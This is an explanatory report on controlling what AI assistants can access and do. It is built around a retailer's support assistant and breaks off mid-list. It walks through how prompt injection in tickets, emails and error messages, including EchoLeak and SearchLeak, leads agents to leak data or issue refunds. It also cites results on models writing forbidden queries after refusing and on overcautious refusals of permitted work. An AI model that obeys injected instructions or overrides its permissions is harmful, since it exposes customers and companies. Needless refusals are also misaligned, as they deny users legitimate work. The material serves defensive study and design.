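Differential privacy adds randomness to training to guarantee that including or omitting any one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. For *k* related records, however, the limit rises to e^(kε). If 20 tickets mention the same confidential recall, the limit at ε = 1 is about 485 million, which is no protection in practice. A company can choose a smaller ε, but the model learns less from everyone's files. Bhatt and colleagues are therefore right that differential privacy is a poor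 substitute for access control, although it can limit what a model reveals about a customer with only one ticket.

Limiting a model's data to what its whole audience may see is deterministic only if the access lists are correct and the software knows who all the participants are. It also doesn't stop a user from pasting an answer into the wrong channel. Weaker, probabilistic defenses remain useful against errors like these. Training a model to refuse people in the wrong role is also probabilistic.

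### Files that were open by mistake

An assistant can follow every access list and still reveal information the company meant to keep private, a problem called oversharing. Suppose someone at the retailer saved a salary spreadsheet three years ago in a folder that all employees can open, and nobody noticed because nobody had a reason to look there. When Priya asks the assistant what supervisors earn, it finds the spreadsheet in seconds. Bhatt and colleagues cite a 2024 report that Copilot customers had discovered the tool could let employees read HR documents and the CEO's emails.

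The participant rule doesn't help, since every participant is on the spreadsheet's access list. The method for choosing training files makes the problem worse, because a file that everyone can read can be used to train every model. The company could then have to retrain those models to remove the file's contents.

The remedy is to correct the permissions, preferably before turning on the assistant. Microsoft provides reports that list sites shared with "Everyone except external users" and sites that share content with more than a chosen number of people. It recommends running them weekly, especially when a company first starts using Copilot. It also advises companies to make sure every site has a valid owner. The owner has to decide whether broad access was intended, because the reports don't distinguish sensitive files from harmless ones.

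The retailer can avoid most of this work for the support assistant by indexing only the few folders it needs. A company that wants an assistant to search everything can hide doubtful sites while it reviews them, using a setting such as Microsoft's Restricted Content Discovery. In the company's May tests, Copilot could no longer find files on a hidden site unless the user had recently worked with them. The setting doesn't change the files' permissions, so anyone who could open them before still can.

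## How well models enforce role permissions themselves

Letting the model enforce permissions avoids the work of filtering data before the model sees it. The retailer could give the assistant the whole order database, describe each role's permissions in the system prompt, tell it that Priya works in support, and rely on it to refuse requests for anything she isn't allowed to see. Most tests of this arrangement use databases, because an ordinary program can determine whether the model should answer. The model should refuse a question if answering it requires a table or column that the user's role can't read.

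### Database questions under four roles

Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, used two public collections of questions, Spider and BIRD, in which a model has to turn each question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. BIRD's databases are larger and more complicated. The researchers gave every database four roles. The first could read everything, the second only some tables, the third every table but only some columns, and the fourth just a few non-sensitive tables. They then compared three designs:

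1. **One prompt.** The model receives the database's structure, the access policy, the user's identity and the question. It either writes a query or refuses.
2. **Generator and verifier.** One model writes the query without seeing the policy. A second model lists the tables and columns the query uses, compares them with the policy, and allows or denies it.
3. **Fine-tuning.** The researchers train a model on examples that pair each question and role with the right response, which is either a query or "Access Denied".

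They measured recall, the share of forbidden questions that the system refused, and precision, the share of its refusals that were justified. Recall gives the number of false permits per 1,000 forbidden questions, which is 1,000 × (1 − recall). These are the results on Spider when the prompt contained no worked examples:

| Model | False permits, one prompt | False permits, with verifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
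| GPT-4o-mini | 292 | 138 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 81 | 132 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 423 | 124 |
| Mistral 7B | 439 | 158 |

The values in the last column are similar because GPT-4o-mini was the verifier in every row. Mistral's large improvement therefore comes partly from using a better model to make the decision. GPT-4o-mini's own row is a fairer test of splitting the job, and its false permits fell by about half with the verifier. DeepSeek had more false permits with the verifier, although more of its refusals were justified.

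Fine-tuning worked better on the dataset used for training. Mistral, fine-tuned on Spider, wrongly permitted 71 of every 1,000 forbidden questions on Spider, but 193 of every 1,000 on BIRD, whose databases it had not trained on.

Klisura and colleagues summarize each system with an F1 score, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. GPT-4o-mini with a verifier had a precision of 0.893 and a recall of 0.862, for an F1 of 0.877. But F1 doesn't show which kind of mistake a system makes, and a system with a mediocre score can be nearly useless. If half the questions are forbidden, a system that refuses everything scores 0.67. Mistral also scored 0.67 when it was used instead as the verifier of GPT-4o-mini's queries. It caught 95% of the forbidden ones, but nearly half of its refusals blocked questions that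 the user was allowed to ask.

Longer policies made every design less reliable. On BIRD, the verifier design's F1 fell from 0.90 with short policies (2,700 characters on average) to 0.69 with long ones (22,700). It is unclear which mistakes increased, because the paper's figures for long policies conflict. The recall of 0.974 implies that 2.6% of forbidden questions got through, but the reported false-permit rate is 33.0%. Either way, the retailer should show a model only the permissions of the person asking, not the company's whole policy.

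Some smaller models also wrote "Access Denied" but then wrote the forbidden query anyway, so software that uses such a model has to discard everything after a refusal.

Two earlier benchmarks go beyond database queries. OrgAccess gives a model a list of an employee's permissions and a workplace request, which the model must grant in full, grant in part or reject. Klisura and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on it. With a single prompt, the model's average F1 across the three decisions was 0.29 on the easy requests and 0.20 on the hard ones, which combine several permissions. It never correctly granted full access on the hard requests. Adding a verifier raised the F1 scores to only 0.38 and 0.25. *ACCESS DENIED INC* (Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar, 2025) tests "sensitivity awareness", a model's ability to take account of access restrictions when it answers employees' questions about company data.

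### Results from newer models

Klisura and colleagues presented their study at a conference in March 2026, but the models they tested were small or already old. Fei, Jiang and colleagues tested stronger models in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026). They used a language model to invent plausible roles for 53 databases, had four specialists review the roles, and paired them with questions from Spider, BIRD and LiveSQLBench. LiveSQLBench is the hardest of the three and includes requests to change data.

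Fei and colleagues report violations as a share of all requests. For GPT-5, these were 2.6% on Spider, 10.5% on BIRD and 17.8% on LiveSQLBench. Dividing by the share of requests that were forbidden (47%, 65% and 76%) gives a rough number of violations per 1,000 forbidden requests:

| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | about 60 | about 160 | about 230 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 100 | about 120 | about 170 |

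These figures are slightly too high, because some violations occurred when a model used a forbidden column to answer a permitted question. The roles also differ from the ones Klisura and colleagues used, so the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable. Still, GPT-5 was far from reliable on complicated databases. Claude had fewer violations on the hardest set but refused roughly a third of the permitted requests there.

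Nearly two-thirds of GPT-5-mini's violations on BIRD used only permitted columns, so they leaked no restricted data. The model should have refused, but it answered a slightly different question with the data it was allowed to use. If Priya asks for the profit on each kettle and the assistant gives her the revenue instead, she may act on the wrong number.

Hiding the forbidden columns from the model can make this worse. When Fei and colleagues described only the permitted parts of each BIRD database, GPT-5-mini's violation rate rose from 12.7% to 26.8% of all requests. Most of the extra violations were substitutions of this kind, though the model also guessed the names of real hidden columns more often. Weaker models improved, but still had high violation rates. The case for filtering the data itself still holds, because a guessed column name returns nothing if the model's software can't read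 the column.

Step-by-step reasoning seems to help some models a lot. The reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2 broke the rules in 2.1% of Spider requests, compared with 33.6% for the non-reasoning version. But a reasoning model from Snowflake often concluded that it should refuse and then wrote a query anyway.

The best result comes from a newer open model with a narrower task. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models as reviewers that approve or block an action before it runs. One test used 1,215 requests from published examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two programs that calculate permissions from formal rules. The model received the policy and the relevant facts, and the researchers compared its decision with the program's.

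| Reviewer | Forbidden requests approved (of 448) | Permitted requests approved (of 767) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 12 | 588 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, then GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 586 |

Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved only one request, letting a user named Bob view a folder because he owned a document inside it. Its error rate was about two wrong approvals per 1,000 forbidden requests, far better than the earlier results, although the public examples may have been in its training data. Adding a second reviewer removed this mistake but blocked 171 more legitimate requests. In an office, that many wrong refusals would probably lead someone to switch the reviewer off or grant broader permissions.

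When Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to list the policy's requirements and the evidence along with its decision, it failed to give a usable decision on at least 117 of 160 requests, and the software blocked all of them. A company that counted only blocked requests would mistake these failures for good judgment, so it should also count how many permitted requests go through.

### Training a model to recognize roles

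*Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues, 2025) explores three ways to build role awareness into a model. Two use a classifier to decide whether a role may make a request. One classifier is based on BERT, a small older language model, and the other on a large language model. The third method trains the answering model itself to adjust its response to the user's role. The researchers adapted one dataset from existing collections of instructions and generated another to resemble requests inside a company. Their tests included mismatched roles and attempts to get around the restrictions. Klisura and colleagues object that the datasets are small and simplified, and that the study doesn't compare training with prompting or a verifier.

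A practical advantage of a classifier is that ordinary software can use its decision to block a forbidden request before it reaches the answering model. This avoids cases where the model refuses and then gives the forbidden answer anyway. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) instead trains the answering model to reason about permissions before it responds, by matching the user's permission labels with those the task requires.

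Fei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-SQLCoder-8B, a model specialized for database queries, on questions from the Spider benchmark with roles attached. The model went from refusing almost no forbidden requests to refusing 91% of them, but the share of permitted requests it answered correctly fell from 61% to 45%. On the BIRD benchmark, which it had not trained on, this share fell from 38% to 17%. The model had learned to refuse more often without becoming equally good at telling which requests to refuse. A company using this approach might therefore have to train and test the model again for each new database.

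### Steering internal representations

Another method changes the model's internal calculations while it writes. At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared hidden states for the same question with and without a description of the user's permissions. The permissions shifted the hidden states in consistent directions, and a few directions accounted for most of the change. In Qwen2.5-7B, whose hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, 13 dimensions captured 80% of the change.

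Their system, Permit, learns a small set of these directions and an adjustment for each permission level. Let *h* be the hidden state and *R* a matrix that picks out the learned directions. Permit then works in three steps:

1. It reduces the hidden state to the part related to permissions: *z* = *Rh*.
2. It applies the adjustment for permission level *k*: *z′* = *W*ₖ*z* + *b*ₖ.
3. It adds the change back to the hidden state: *h′* = *h* + α*R*ᵀ(*z′* − *z*).

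The matrix *W*ₖ and the list of numbers *b*ₖ come from training, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. Restricted information still leaks if the adjustment is too weak, and the model also leaves out information the user is allowed to see if it is too strong. The rest of the model stays unchanged.

Sun and colleagues tested Permit on medical-system records with four roles, each with four permission levels. The leakage rate is the share of responses that revealed restricted information.

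| Model | No restrictions | Permissions in the prompt | Permit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.8% | 9.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97.0% | 42.2% | 2.5% |

The quality of permitted answers stayed about the same on Llama and improved on Qwen. Permit's leakage on Llama was 1.0% with added prompts meant to override the permissions, compared with 14.0% for the permission prompt.

These results are strong, but they come from two small models and one dataset, and a leakage rate of 0.0% in a test does not guarantee that nothing will leak in use. Sun and colleagues describe Permit as a way to strengthen existing access controls, not replace them. Permit also requires access to the model's hidden states. The retailer rents its model through an API that returns only text, so it would have to run an open model on its own servers to use Permit.

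### The instruction hierarchy

A model that follows permissions written in its system prompt also has to keep following them when a later message contradicts them. Providers train models to use an instruction hierarchy, which ranks messages by where they come from. System messages rank highest, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool results. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. It should treat tool results as information rather than as instructions.

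McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, measured this in 32 model configurations. They work for HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products. Their 2,323 conflicts test two parts of the hierarchy. In some, the user asks for something that the system prompt forbids. In the others, a document or web page that a tool returns contains an instruction that the user never gave. The scores show how often each model kept to the higher-ranked instruction:

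| Model | System over user | User over tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

The retailer should test both kinds of conflict because, as Grok's scores show, a model that refuses Priya's conflicting instructions may still follow those in a customer's ticket.

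The average also varied with the type of rule. In the tool conflicts, models protected restricted information 80.3% of the time, but kept to the expected language and format only 49.8% of the time. In the user conflicts, they obeyed a ban on all tool calls only 53.2% of the time. Compliance with system rules rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the prompt included stronger language, including an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule. Adding this language is worthwhile because it takes the retailer only a few extra lines of text.

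Even a model that always followed the hierarchy would not provide role-based access control, because the hierarchy ranks types of message, not people. Priya and her supervisor Lena both write user messages, which have the same rank. The retailer's software therefore has to use a higher-ranked message to tell the model who is asking, and the model still has to apply the right permissions. The software should also deliver customers' tickets as tool results, because tickets pasted into Priya's message get the rank of a user message. McCauley and colleagues wrote their conflicts in advance, so the scores don't show how well a model would resist an attacker who adapts to its defenses.

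### Letting the database decide

None of these methods is necessary to keep Priya out of a forbidden column. Databases have enforced such rules for decades:

1. An administrator creates a database role for support staff and grants it permission to read particular tables and columns.
2. When Priya asks a question, the retailer's software connects to the database under that role.
3. The model writes a query.
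4. The database compares every table and column in the query with the role's grants, and rejects the query if any permission is missing.

If the grants are correct, no query reads a forbidden column, whatever the model wrote and whoever influenced it. The second step matters most because if the software connects under the assistant's service account instead, Priya can get anything the assistant can read.

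The database studies used ordinary programs to label each request as permitted or forbidden. A company whose policy is precise enough to grade a model this way can usually enforce it without a model. Tool restrictions can also be enforced outside the model. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, found that models still chose forbidden tools in 4.0% to 37.0% of adversarial tests when the prompt listed the allowed ones, while hiding the forbidden tools from the model made such choices impossible.

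Fei and colleagues agree that the database should enforce the rules, but argue that the model's judgment still matters. Suppose a sales analyst who may not read the employee table asks which departments earn the most revenue per employee. The database rejects the query with an error message. Some databases hide the forbidden values instead, which can produce a misleading answer. A model that knows the analyst's permissions can explain the problem or suggest a question the analyst is allowed to ask. The retailer should therefore tell the model about permissions to make it more helpful, and let the database enforce them.

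Grants can't enforce every restriction. A user who may read hourly wages and hours worked can calculate a salary, even if the salary column is off limits. Free text is a bigger problem. Suppose a supervisor's note on a ticket combines advice about the warranty with a suspicion that the customer is committing fraud, and Priya may see only the advice. The database can only grant or withhold the whole note, so if she needs a summary of the advice, a person or a model has to separate the two. Klisura and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to summaries and reports, where violations are subtler and harder to measure.

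The retailer can avoid some of these cases by giving supervisors a separate field for suspicions, which the database can then protect. For existing notes, a model could suggest what to remove, and Lena could check the result before Priya sees it.

Permissions that exist only in ordinary language raise a similar difficulty. If Lena emails a colleague to say that he may approve refunds until Friday, then withdraws that permission on Wednesday, the order system has no record of either message. Jing and colleagues tested 160 written cases that included delegations and withdrawals like these, and Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard each judged all of them correctly. A good model could read Lena's emails and propose the change, but she should confirm it in the order system, which can then apply the same rule to every refund.

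## How prompt injection misuses a user's permissions

Even if the order system checks every permission correctly, an outsider can get the assistant to use Priya's permissions for him. Suppose a customer named Colin opens a ticket about a toaster that arrived on time and works. Below a short complaint, he adds a paragraph that reads like a note from the returns department. According to the note, his order qualifies for a $45 refund, and the reply should include the delivery address from a second order, which belongs to someone else. Priya has a long queue and asks the assistant to deal with the ticket.

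1. The retailer's software fetches the ticket and adds it to the request.
2. The model receives Priya's request, the complaint and the false note as one stream of text, and treats the note as part of the job.
3. It produces three tool calls: look up the second order, refund $45 and email Colin.
4. The software finds Priya's session, checks her permissions and runs each call under the service account.

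Every check passes:

| Check | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Is the API key valid for this model? | Yes |
| Is Priya signed in, and is the ticket hers? | Yes |
| May support staff look up orders? | Yes |
| May support staff refund $45? | Yes, the limit is $50 |
| May support staff email customers? | Yes |

All of these answers are correct. Priya is allowed to do each of these things, and she did ask the assistant to handle the ticket. But the refund and the address were Colin's idea, and he has no right to either. The log will show Priya as the requester.

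If the retailer restricted lookups to orders on the open ticket, the other customer's address would stay private. The refund would still go through, because it is for Colin's own order and below the limit.

The assistant is a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's story, but it is harder to fix. The compiler's user could choose only a file name, whereas Colin's text can influence which tools the assistant calls, in what order and with what values. For this reason, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's NCSC, calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies.

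### Direct and indirect injection

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct injection, which arrives in the user's own message, from indirect injection, which arrives in content the agent reads while it works. If Priya tries a direct injection to get a friend a $400 refund, she may well get the model to agree, but the order system still applies her $50 limit. Colin's injection is indirect and gives him rights he never had. Narisetty and colleagues therefore treat injection in agents as a problem of authorization rather than harmful content.

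Indirect injections also vary in strength with where they appear. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, studied coding agents that work with software run by other teams. They put exactly the same malicious text in three places and measured how often the agent carried out the attacker's action:

| Where the text appeared | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A debugging file | 8.9% | 2.2% |
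| A log from the running software | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| An error message after the agent's own action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

The other team's software was allowed to report its own errors but not to change the victim's files. The agent changed them for it, presumably because error messages normally contain advice on what to do next. The retailer has similar connections. If the assistant checks deliveries through a courier's tracking service, an error message from the courier may be more dangerous than a strange paragraph in a ticket.

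### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Web developers have dealt with a similar problem before. Suppose the retailer's website has a box for an order number, and the software builds a database query by joining the developer's SQL to whatever the customer types. A customer who types a fragment of SQL can change what the query does, perhaps so that it returns everyone's orders. This is SQL injection, and the standard cure is a parameterized query:

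1. The developer writes the query with a placeholder where the order number will go.
2. The database parses the query, which fixes what it does and which tables it uses.
3. The software then supplies the customer's text, which the database can treat only as a value.

If a customer types SQL now, the database looks for an order with that peculiar number and finds nothing.

A model can't separate the system prompt from the ticket as reliably as a database separates a query from its values, although the labels on messages resemble placeholders. Narisetty and colleagues explain that a database can separate code from data because SQL has a grammar. Natural language has no grammar that marks some sentences as commands and others as information, and providers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. A label makes the model more likely to treat the ticket as information but doesn't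 guarantee that it will. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

Even if a model could label every sentence perfectly, it would still face the problem that a ticket is supposed to change what the assistant does, whereas an order number never needs to change what a query does. If a customer reports a broken kettle and asks for a refund, the assistant should look up the order and perhaps pay the refund. Colin also asks for a refund in his ticket, but his note is an injection because he claims an authority he lacks. The wording alone can't settle whether he has that authority.

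The comparison is still useful because developers defeated SQL injection by structuring queries safely, not by getting better at recognizing malicious input. Narisetty and colleagues write that "detection lost and structure won", and they want controls outside the model to provide the structure for agents. David C rejects the comparison but recommends much the same thing. The disagreement is mostly about what developers will infer from the word "injection", since those who expect a simple fix like the parameterized query may give an agent powers that are safe only if the fix exists. Even SQL injection took a long time to bring under control. The attack dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them.

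### EchoLeak and SearchLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot searches an employee's emails, files and chats using that employee's permissions. Researchers have twice shown that an outsider could use it to steal what it found.

To exploit the first flaw, EchoLeak, an attacker only had to send an employee an email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack in three stages. The email seemed to cover common office topics. When the employee later asked Copilot about one of those topics, Copilot's search retrieved the email along with internal material. The email's instructions then led Copilot to put sensitive information in a web address in its answer, and the employee's browser contacted that address automatically. The employee didn't have to click on anything or even open the email.

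Anything in Copilot's context could leak, including the chat history and any files and messages the search had retrieved. Ravia, whose team at Aim Labs found the flaw, compares the email to a program with few privileges that uses a more powerful one to reach protected files, a pattern known as a confused deputy. Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, according to Willison (2025). Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that the flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and that there was no evidence of real attacks.

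Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a second flaw, in Copilot's enterprise search. The victim had only to click a link to Microsoft's own website, and Copilot ran text in the link as a prompt as soon as the page opened. In the demonstration, Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and leaked an email title that included a security code. The same method could have reached meeting details and company files in SharePoint and OneDrive. Microsoft's advisory *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on June 4, rates the flaw "Critical" but scores it only 6.5, since it required a click and did not let the attacker change any data. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw, knew of no attacks and said customers did not need to do anything.

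SearchLeak has features of both direct and indirect injection, because the attacker's text arrived as if the victim had typed it. The instruction hierarchy would have ranked that text as a user message, so a model that applied the hierarchy correctly could still have obeyed it. The retailer should therefore avoid any feature that lets a link fill in and send a prompt on Priya's behalf.

Both attacks also relied on ordinary web flaws to get the data out. Varonis says that SearchLeak required all three of its flaws, so fixing any one of them would have stopped the attack. This helps Microsoft, which can fix a web page far more reliably than it can change how a model responds to a sentence. But as far as Ravia knows, customers' administrators had no setting that could have prevented EchoLeak.

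According to Willison, such leaks generally require access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. The support assistant meets all three conditions because it can read orders, reads untrusted text in tickets and can send email. Removing any one of these would prevent this kind of leak, but Colin's refund requires only untrusted text and a tool that pays out money.

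### How common injection is

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count of injections, taken from the public web. The study searched an archive of 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for phrases typical of injection, and a review of the matches confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Site operators had placed 81% of the injections on their own pages, and most were not attempts at theft. Common purposes across the study's full collection included detecting AI crawlers, protecting content and improving a site's reputation.

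They also tested such injections on 13 models in 5,200 trials. The models complied at most 8% of the time, and the worst results came from smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the software kept the page's structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. The retailer could easily make the same improvement by having its software pass on a ticket with its fields intact instead of merging everything into one block of text.

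The web count is probably too low, because a search for known phrases misses anything phrased differently. The EchoLeak email read like advice to its human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the search would probably have missed it. Google ran a similar search and reported in April 2026 that malicious injections had risen 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most looked like pranks or experiments, and few used the more advanced techniques researchers had already published.

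Data on prompt injection in web pages is a poor guide to support tickets, because an attacker can use a ticket to seek a refund. Figures from deployed systems are scarcer and come mostly from companies that sell protection against such attacks. Check Point Research (2026) reports that detections of long malicious prompts, a type more common in attacks through documents and agents, rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of the prompts it observed. These detections include any false alarms and don't measure how many attacks worked. Even at a tenth of that rate, a retailer with 10,000 tickets a month would receive about ten malicious ones.

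### Filters

A filter is a separate program, often a small model, that examines incoming text and blocks whatever looks like an injection. Microsoft had one in front of Copilot, and Ravia reports that EchoLeak got past it easily because the email appeared to address a person. A filter that blocked such emails would also block many ordinary ones, because office emails often tell people what to do.

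Lists of forbidden phrases are weaker still, because an attacker can always reword. Filters that use a model can recognize some rewordings, but the attacker can try to manipulate that model too. These filters can also look better in tests than they are. Narisetty and colleagues cite a detector called Attention Tracker that separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of the attacks in another collection. A simple attack designed against the detector raised the miss rate to 100%.

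The retailer should still use a filter if it is cheap, because it will stop the crude, copied injections that make up most of those researchers find on the web. In Khodayari and colleagues' combined collection, 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases.

### Marking untrusted text

Marking shows the model which parts of the prompt came from outside, for example by wrapping a ticket in tags and stating that everything between them is information, not instructions. David C recommends it to make attacks harder, but warns that the underlying technology doesn't make this distinction itself. A related method, sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the attacker's text doesn't come last.

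Developers can also add a warning to the prompt, but it is hard to write one that stops attacks without blocking legitimate work. When Fu and colleagues gave coding agents a general security warning, most attacks still worked. Explicitly banning particular operations stopped many more attacks but also made the agents refuse a lot of legitimate work. A similar ban for the support assistant might be "never issue a refund because of something written in a ticket", which would also rule out most of the refunds that customers deserve.

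### Training

Providers can also train a model on examples of injections and reward it for ignoring them. Collecting more examples may not improve this training. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers in Canada, China and Sweden ran two automated attack tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 tasks. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen.

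| Attack tool | Successful attacks collected | Worst result after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PISmith | 7,132 | 19 of 40 tasks hijacked |
| RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 11 of 40 tasks hijacked |

The larger collection produced the weaker defense in three of the four setups tested. The researchers think that once a tool finds a trick that works, it keeps reusing it with new wording, so the model sees thousands of versions of a few attacks. The test was small, and its 40 tasks were ones where simple attacks had already succeeded against the untrained model. But the result is a good reason to distrust a vendor who advertises only the number of attacks used in training.

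The researchers then built PIPETTE, a system that rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against the resulting agents. The trained Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62% before training, so the protection did not come from excessive caution. Attackers who could revise their text about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

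### Attackers who adapt

That gap between standard and revised attacks is typical. Many developers tested their defenses against a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker can learn how a defense works and adjust the text until something gets through. Narisetty and colleagues describe a study in which Nasr and colleagues adapted attacks in this way to twelve published defenses, including examples of filtering, marking and training. The original papers had reported almost no successful attacks against most of these defenses, but the adaptive attacks defeated most of them.

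The defenses can still help, because someone like Colin may not know which model the retailer uses and may give up after two or three tickets. But a success rate from a fixed test is closer to a best case than to an average.

### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

A success rate for a single attempt is of little use without the rate after many attempts. Narisetty and colleagues report that adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a success rate on coding tasks of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred.

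If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.047, this gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured figures are lower, so the attempts can't be independent with equal odds. The likeliest reason is that some targets resist far better than others. After the weak targets have fallen, further attempts fall mostly on the strong ones. A deliberately simple model shows how well this fits. Suppose attacks never work on 37% of targets, and work 7.5% of the time on the rest:

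| Attempts | Measured | Independent, equal odds | 37% of targets never fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

Other mixtures would also fit three data points, and real targets probably differ by degree instead of falling into two groups. An average hides the weak targets. An attacker can look for the 63%, so the retailer needs to know which of its own tasks are among them.

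Attack success against the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, varied widely with the environment. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards reduced the 78.6% figure to 57.1%. A company that read only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of letting the same model use a browser.

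Newer models are much more resistant. The Decoder gives results from a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which attackers had 15 attempts:

| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks in coding succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an external test of indirect injection.

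This is real progress but not a guarantee, since zero successes in 129 scenarios would be unsurprising even if the true rate were 2%. The results also apply only to the kinds of attack tested. In October 2026, Fu and colleagues reported that attacks using malicious text in error messages succeeded 58.7% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Code and 61.3% of the time against OpenAI's Codex. Both products blocked several attacks that contained openly dangerous commands, but many of those worked after the researchers reworded them as routine troubleshooting advice. These figures don't contradict Anthropic's, because the models and tasks differ, but they suggest that an agent can be very resistant to injections in the places its developers tested and much less resistant elsewhere.

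The retailer also can't treat a 2% attack success rate like a 2% rate of accidental errors. When the assistant misjudges refunds, the mistakes are scattered across ordinary tickets, and the retailer can estimate their average cost. An attacker who finds wording that works can send it again the next day, or share it with customers of every company that uses the same assistant. The order system's $50 limit caps the loss on each refund, but nothing caps the harm from emailing a customer's address to a stranger, so the retailer needs a check on outgoing email that doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

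## Checking each tool call outside the model

Filtering, marking and training all try to stop the model from acting on text like Colin's note. Another approach assumes that some notes will fool the model and limits what it can do afterward. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives a strict version of this principle, in which it should be impossible for untrusted input to trigger an action with harmful side effects once an agent has read it.

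The tool call is a good place to apply this limit because it has a fixed structure. An attacker can phrase a false claim of authority in many ways, but a refund call always contains an order number and an amount, which ordinary code can check against a rule. A program that checks every call before it runs is a reference monitor in Anderson's sense.

### A policy for the support assistant

The role table limits what Priya may do in general. A policy for tool calls can also limit what the assistant may do for the ticket she has open:

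| Tool | Allow | Ask a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Look up an order | The order belongs to the customer who opened the ticket | Never |
| Pay a refund | Priya has marked the ticket for a refund, the order is the one on the ticket, and the amount is at most $50 | Priya, if she hasn't marked the ticket; a supervisor, if the amount is above $50 |
| Send an email | The recipient is the address on that customer's account | Never |
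| Anything else | Never | Never |

By default, the software denies any call that no rule covers, as the last row shows. The customer's identity comes from the login that opened the ticket.

Here is the policy applied to the broken kettle, which Priya has marked for a refund, and to Colin's toaster, which she hasn't:

| Call | Kettle | Toaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Look up an order | The customer's own order: allowed | Another customer's order: denied |
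| Pay a refund | $30: allowed | $45: Priya has to confirm |
| Send an email | Address on the account: allowed | Address on the account: allowed |

Colin still gets an email, but it can't contain the other customer's address because the model never received that address. The policy doesn't detect that his note is an injection. It would give the same results if the model had proposed those calls by mistake.

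This policy is short because the assistant has three tools and one kind of job. A general-purpose assistant is harder to restrict because whether it should send a particular email depends on the request. Researchers have built several systems that set limits for each request. These systems differ mainly in where the limits come from.

### Progent: rules for each call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a checker that sits between an agent and its tools. Its policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. Progent handles each call as follows:

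1. It collects the rules for that tool.
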